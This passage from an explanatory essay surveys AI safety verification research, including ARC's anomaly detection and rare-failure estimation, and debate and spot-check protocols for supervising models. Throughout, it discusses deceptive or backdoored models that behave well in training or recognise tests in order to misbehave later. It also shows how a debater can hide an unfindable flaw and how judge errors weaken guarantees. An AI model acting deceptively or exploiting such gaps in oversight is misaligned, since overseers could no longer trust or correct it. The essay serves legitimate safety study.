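The Alignment Research Center illustrates this with a thief who swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture normally stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms, but after the swap it stays the same because the thief made a good copy. Even an atom-for-atom copy would count as an anomaly, since the usual explanation is that small disturbances do not move the atoms, and the thief moved all of them.

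In the pharmacy example, answers might usually look good because they follow from the leaflet and the medical facts. The method would flag an answer that looks good only because the model has predicted what pharmacists will approve. This assumes that the model was honest in the cases used for the explanation. If it was predicting approval in those cases too, that is the usual reason, and a false answer about the supplement would not be an anomaly. Matolcsi raises a similar objection about a model that behaves well in training only because this helps it gain power later. When it turns against its developers, it may be acting for the same reason as before.

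ARC's researchers have also considered detecting tampering by removing some of a plan's actions, since half-finished tampering tends to leave inconsistent evidence. Removing half the actions from an honest plan to guard the diamond may let the diamond disappear, but all the cameras will show that it is gone. Removing half the actions from a plan to fake the footage may leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty room. Matolcsi thinks this is clever but finds several gaps. For example, a thief might try to tamper with the cameras while an honest system defends them. Removing half of the system's actions would leave some cameras undefended, and the conflicting footage would make it look as if the honest system had tampered with them. He says ARC has proposed no solution to this.

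Researchers can test some simpler versions. The original post suggests training a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave, and checking whether a method can tell when the trigger caused an output. Another suggested test uses a story in which a character gets a fact wrong. A good method should distinguish a model that does not know the fact from one portraying an ignorant character. Success on such tests would be encouraging, but a proof would also need an exact definition of "the same reason", and according to the original post, ARC did not yet have an adequate notion of an explanation.

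That is still the main obstacle. The Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview acknowledges that the idea is not yet a well-defined conjecture. Its author says he can't begin to explain how it would work and doubts that anyone else at the center can. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic, but the work is mostly on hold while they study why models perform well.

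## What can be proved once a judge stands in for the specification?

ARC's researchers have mostly set aside the question of why an answer looks good, but they are still working on a problem that needs no definition of truth. Suppose the pharmacy accepts the verdicts of a judge, C, and wants to know how often C flags the answers of its model, M. ARC's researchers try to work this out from the networks' weights. Other researchers try to prove, without using the weights, that a procedure for questioning AI systems leads to the right answer. They treat human judgement as an oracle, a source of answers that can be consulted and is assumed to be correct.

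### Estimating a rate too small to sample

A tester would need about three trillion answers without a failure to show that a model's failure rate is below one in a trillion, so developers usually search for failures deliberately. In adversarial training, a red team looks for inputs that make the model misbehave, and the developers train the model until it no longer misbehaves on them. The Alignment Research Center points out that users may search harder than the red team did, and that a deceptive model may recognise a test and behave well until the test is over.

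ARC suggests thinking of the red team as a distribution D over questions. The team's methods turn a series of partly random choices into a question, so they have some chance of producing a failure even if they never do. If someone could calculate that chance, developers could train the model to reduce it without having found any bad inputs.

ARC's basic method passes a probability distribution through the network layer by layer. It starts with a description of the questions and approximates how the first layer's activations vary across them. It uses this to describe the second layer, and so on up to the judge's output. The estimate is the probability it gives to "flagged". Bound propagation also goes through the layers in order, but it carries ranges that cover the worst case instead of probabilities.

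The simplest version describes the activations in each layer with a bell curve, using their averages, their spreads and how each pair varies together. Suppose a unit computes y = max(0, x), where x follows a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. Half the values of y are exactly 0, so they don't form a bell curve, but the method approximates them with a bell curve that has the same average (0.40) and standard deviation (0.58). If the judge flags any y above 3, the true rate of flagged values is about 1,350 in a million. The bell curve estimate is about 4 in a million, less than 1/300 of the true rate.

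In ARC's example, C flags an action only when 20 features are all active, and each is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the chance that all 20 are active together is (1/100)^20, or 10^-40, which is far too small to measure by sampling. But as with Matolcsi's three rare properties of a prompt, the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence.

### When the layers repeat a calculation

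Thomas Read of ARC found a simple network on which the method fails. Its first layer computes h(x), where h is a complicated function that looks random and equals 1 on half of all inputs. The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results match. They always match, so the network always outputs 1. But a simple description of the first layer's activations cannot capture how h(x) depends on x, so the method treats the two results as independent coin flips and estimates the probability of a match as 0.5.

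The error can be much larger. If a network made 20 such comparisons with different functions and flagged the input when all of them matched, it would flag every input, but the method would estimate the flagging rate at about one in a million.

ARC hopes to fix this by noticing that both layers do the same calculation and treating the result as a single coin flip. That requires describing all the layers at once, which creates another problem. If the description includes only activations that some real input could produce, it can't give a positive probability of failure without in effect finding an input that causes one. If it also includes impossible combinations, a network that checks its own calculations will appear to fail checks that it always passes. ARC therefore considers the layer-by-layer framework fundamentally flawed. It expects better methods to track summary quantities, such as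 averages and correlations, without tying them to any particular distribution.

Even a much better method of this kind would not produce a proof. The probabilistic claim is that the flag rate of this particular system is at most ε, and an estimate of 10^-40 does not rule out a true rate of 10^-4. ARC accepts that accurate estimates are computationally infeasible in general. It wants estimates good enough to distinguish a deceptive model from a harmless one.

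### Experiments on rare outputs

In *Low probability estimation in language models*, Wu and Hilton compared four estimation methods on small language models. They used eight input distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal digits and Python code ending in a colon. For each distribution, they picked 256 tokens that the model outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was limited to about as much computation as 65,000 runs of the model, so plain sampling would usually never produce a given token.

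Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution where the event is more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose the pharmacy's judge flags answers only when a question mentions both wine and liver disease, which one question in a million does. A tester could draw questions from a distribution where half of them mention both. This makes such questions 500,000 times more common, so she counts each flagged answer as 1/500,000 of an answer. If 500 of 1,000 answers are flagged, her estimate is 500 ÷ 500,000 ÷ 1,000, or one in a million, which is the true rate.

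The other two methods do not need a sample in which the event occurs. They run the model on ordinary inputs, fit a distribution to its activations or output scores, and extrapolate to values that did not appear. The better one splits the final activations into two parts that it treats as independent and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,000 samples give over four billion artificial ones.

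Both importance sampling methods beat both extrapolation methods. The simpler importance sampler, which adjusts each token separately, did better on the smaller models, while the one that searches for combinations of tokens did better on the larger ones. The cruder extrapolation method was barely better than always guessing the same number.

ARC still prefers extrapolation because importance sampling has to find real examples of the event. For example, importance sampling would fail on a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit number, because nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that gives a chosen hash. But the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random, which gives 2^-256, or about 10^-77.

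These experiments differ greatly from the pharmacy's problem. The event was a single token, which a filter could block, and the input tokens were independent of each other. The post notes that the event could instead be GPT-4 answering "YES" when asked whether the model's code has bugs, but the experiments did not include this.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (ICML 2026) applies importance sampling to whole replies to estimate how often a model gives a harmful reply to a given question when its tokens are picked at random. The researchers make an unsafe version of the model by altering its activations, draw replies from that version, and weight each one by how likely the original model is to write it. According to the abstract, this matches ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around one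 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful replies about 95% of the time.

This is probably the most practical of these methods for the pharmacy today. But it covers one question at a time, and it can miss harmful replies that the unsafe version also rarely gives. It provides an estimate rather than the guaranteed bounds of Wadhwa and colleagues' verifier.

### Beating sampling on random networks

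The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now organises its work around a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. According to its 2026 overview, the conjecture is that for any type of network and any level of precision, some "mechanistic" estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type. ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour.

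The overview gives an example from arithmetic in which each whole number up to 2^30 (about a billion) scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and their average score is 0.05. A sampler would estimate that the average for the whole billion is also 0.05. A mechanistic estimator might instead presume that the unchecked scores cancel out and count only the 1,000 known scores, which add up to 50. Its estimate would be 50 divided by a billion, which is practically zero.

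Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026; a different Wu) proved a result of this kind for simple networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They estimate the average output of a network with a fixed number of layers, n units in each layer, random weights and inputs drawn at random from a bell curve. To get a typical error of ε, sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of roughly n² operations each, so the total computation grows as n²/ε². They proved that their best algorithm's computation grows only as n/ε², if ε is no larger than about 1/n and the units use polynomial functions. Ignoring constant factors, the algorithm would need a thousandth of the computation that sampling does for a network 1,000 units wide.

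The algorithm improves on the bell curves by also tracking higher cumulants, numbers that measure how a distribution departs from a bell curve. Tracking more of them reduces the error but takes more computation. The experiments used networks with four hidden layers of 256 units and max(0, z) in place of polynomials. In some cases, the algorithms beat sampling by a factor of over 100. Their advantage grew as events became rarer, which is encouraging for ARC's purpose, but they perform worse as networks get deeper.

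This theorem about estimation bounds the average error over random weights, not the error for any particular network, and trained weights are far from random. ARC itself says that treating a trained model as a random network would give a terrible estimate of its failure rate.

ARC plans to watch the network during training, record each piece of structure as it forms, and use those records to correct the estimate. Looking only at the finished weights may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible analysis of its code reveals anything beyond its inputs and outputs, and someone could in principle scramble a network's weights the same way. According to the overview, ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this training-time step.

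### Could this work on realistic questions?

In *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi asks for the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words from the dictionary, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". He thinks it is clearly impossible to estimate this reliably, because a story could reach that ending in a vast number of unlikely ways. He wrote this before the results on random networks, but those results do little to help answer his question.

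He is more hopeful about training the model to reduce the estimate, even if the estimate is not an accurate probability. An attacker would look for input distributions on which the estimate is high, and developers would train the model to lower it. But it seems very hard to describe a realistic distribution on which the model might fail without knowing any input on which it does. Training might also lower the estimate without lowering the risk.

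A trigger that appears in no test distribution, such as the prime factors of RSA-2048, is an even harder case. A perfect estimate would still show a negligible risk, and Matolcsi expects such a faint signal to be lost in the noise of training.

ARC again replies that an estimate only needs to reflect the information in the model, or in the process that trained it. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever its input satisfies a logical formula with 100 clauses, each joining three different variables with "or". A random input satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so a simple estimate is (7/8)^100, or about 1.6 in a million. This is the correct average for random formulas. If training selected the formula because many inputs satisfy it, the estimate will be far too low. But training must have used some information to select it, and ARC hopes that an estimator that follows the training process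 can use the same information. If the model encodes a prediction that a particular trigger will appear, the estimator should also take that into account.

Matolcsi agrees that extracting the model's own expectation would be valuable, but says this is just the problem of eliciting latent knowledge again. That seems right for a model planning to misbehave. ARC's standard also offers little to the pharmacy, which is mainly worried about accidental mistakes. The pharmacy's model probably has no information about how often it will mislead people, so an estimate only as well informed as the model could be badly wrong.

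### Checking one step of a long argument

A different approach is to prove results about how people supervise AI systems. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) consider tasks that people could check properly only by making a very large number of judgements. They show that having two models compete can reduce the number of judgements people need to make to a few.

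Suppose the pharmacy's model writes a 1,000-sentence guide to a medicine, and the pharmacy will publish it only if a pharmacist finds every sentence acceptable. Checking it directly would take the pharmacist 1,000 judgements. In a debate, model A writes down the verdict the pharmacist would give on each sentence, followed by the overall result. Model B either accepts this record or disputes one line, and the pharmacist checks only that line. If the overall result is wrong, at least one line must be wrong and B can win by finding it, but if the whole record is correct, B has no error to find.

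The theorem covers any procedure with T steps, some of which consult an oracle for human judgement. If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, there is a debate in which the honest side always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The honest debater needs about T log T steps. The verifier, who decides the winner, makes a constant number of oracle queries, regardless of T. This version of debate allows cross-examination, questioning separate copies of a model that cannot see each other's answers.

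People do not always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a version of their result for an oracle whose answers are partly random. In their example, A reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and excludes one for a flaw in its methods. A must also predict what share of human raters would agree about the flaw, say three quarters. If B objects, raters examine that study, and A wins if the share who agree is close enough to its prediction.

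The number of queries now grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the procedure is to small changes in people's judgements. Changing the probability of each verdict by at most δ changes the probability of the final result by less than K × δ. The honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate can raise that probability.

The theorem is much less practical than "a constant number of queries" suggests. Even with K = 1, the published protocol requires the verifier to sample the disputed judgement about 20 million times. The constants were presumably chosen to keep the proof simple, so better ones may exist. For the 1,000-sentence guide, K can be about 1,000, because a small chance of rejecting each sentence adds up to a large chance of rejecting the guide. The protocol then requires far more judgements than reading the whole guide would. It saves work only when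 K is much smaller than the square root of T.

The theorem also assumes that both debaters, A and B, can predict human judgements very accurately, and that A writes out the whole argument in steps a person could check. It shows that honesty is a winning strategy, but not that training will find it. Once the models are in use, the debate runs without any people, and users trust A's answer unless B objects. A developer who applies this method correctly has therefore not proved that a particular set of weights meets specification B.

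### When nobody can find the flaw

Some arguments are too long to write out, so earlier versions of debate let debater A split a claim into a few subclaims. Debater B picks one to dispute, A splits that one further, and so on until they reach a subclaim a person can judge. But A can hide a false step where nobody can find it.

For example, suppose A claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Both models can run a quick test showing that the number is not prime, so B knows that at least one of these claims is false. But B would have to factor the number to find out which, and that may be infeasible. B has to guess, and after several rounds it will almost certainly lose.

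*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes B's job from finding the flaw to estimating the probability that each subclaim is true. A then picks a subclaim and says whether B's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim, and in the last round the protocol compares B's estimate with a human judgement. A gains in proportion to B's error, but only if A was right about the direction.

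If one of ten subclaims is false and neither model A nor model B can tell which, B can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one A picks is probably true, so B's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If A hides the flaw again in the next round, B's estimate will be off by about one point. A therefore gains little from an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

The main theorem has two conditions. An honest A must be able to answer every subclaim in its argument, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have only a limited effect on the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. That conclusion is wrong only if at least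 a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. But if a conclusion needs all of its q subclaims to be true, as with the pharmacy's rule that every sentence must be acceptable, ρ equals q.

If both conditions hold for nearly all questions, and training reaches the equilibrium the theorem describes, A answers nearly all questions correctly. If A's argument is unstable, an honest B can still win on average, so the protocol rejects some true claims but does not reward false ones. An earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version corrects the error.

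Stability also reduces the number of debates needed for training. With ten subclaims per round and six rounds, a B that guesses would need about a million debates to catch one hidden flaw. If ρ is 2, a useful training signal requires closer to 64 debates, ignoring constant factors. But the bound on B's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims, so q has to be small.

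In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little of a debate the verifier has to read if the debaters have unlimited computing power. For a calculation with a million logical operations, the verifier needs to read only 23 bits, 20 to identify the operation debater B disputes and three to check it. The result doesn't measure how long a person would need to understand those bits.

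### Checking with a single model

Debate relies on at least one side being honest and on the other side not being much more capable. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) think these assumptions may be unrealistic and look for proofs that need only one model. Such proofs cannot work for every procedure that consults an oracle, such as a human judge. If the result depends on all of a million human judgements, changing a single one could reverse it, and a verifier who checks only a few will probably miss the change.

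They therefore require the procedure to be robust, meaning its result stays the same if a small share of the oracle's answers change. The verifier can then make spot checks. Suppose the pharmacy will approve a guide if pharmacists would accept at least 90% of its sentences, and they would accept 97%. The result would stay the same even if 5% of the verdicts changed. If a model commits to a full list of verdicts and falsifies more than 5% of them, 60 random checks will catch it about 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues give protocols that also work when later questions depend on earlier answers, which is much harder.

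But a robust rule may not be the rule the pharmacy wants. A guide can be 97% acceptable and still contain a sentence telling a patient to take 6,000 mg a day.

### What if the judge or the people are wrong?

The bound on misleading answers is ε divided by C's recall, so mistakes by C can loosen it, but they do not affect a statement about how often C flags answers. If ε is only an estimate, so is the bound, even if the pharmacy knows the recall exactly.

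The debate theorems define the correct answer as whatever the procedure would return with the oracle's answers, so human mistakes in those answers become part of the definition. If every pharmacist wrongly believes that the herbal supplement is safe, an "honest" debater has to predict that they will say so. This is very close to the human simulator, the policy that reports what people would believe. A debater that reported the truth instead would lose, because its opponent could point to the exact line that the pharmacist gets wrong. The opponent needs only one such line, so a 1% error rate gives little protection, since it leaves about ten in a record of 1,000 judgements.

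The theorems handle small random errors better. If K is 5 and the probability of each verdict is off by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final result is off by less than five points. Stability limits errors similarly, though they can still grow from one round to the next. Neither limit covers questions that people reliably get wrong, and both papers leave such systematic errors as an open problem.

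Robust procedures can tolerate even systematic mistakes, provided the mistakes affect few enough of the answers. In the guide example, the pharmacists could be wrong about 2% of the sentences and the result would still be right, but that would leave room for the model to falsify only another 3%. If the pharmacists' mistakes exceed the allowance, the proof no longer guarantees a right result.

The pharmacy can also change what it asks people to judge. Pharmacists who would wrongly call the supplement safe could probably still judge correctly whether a particular case report describes liver damage in a patient who took both products. If the procedure requires a search for such reports, an opponent can win by showing that A left one out. This helps only if the opponent knows about the report and the procedure specifies what people should conclude from it.
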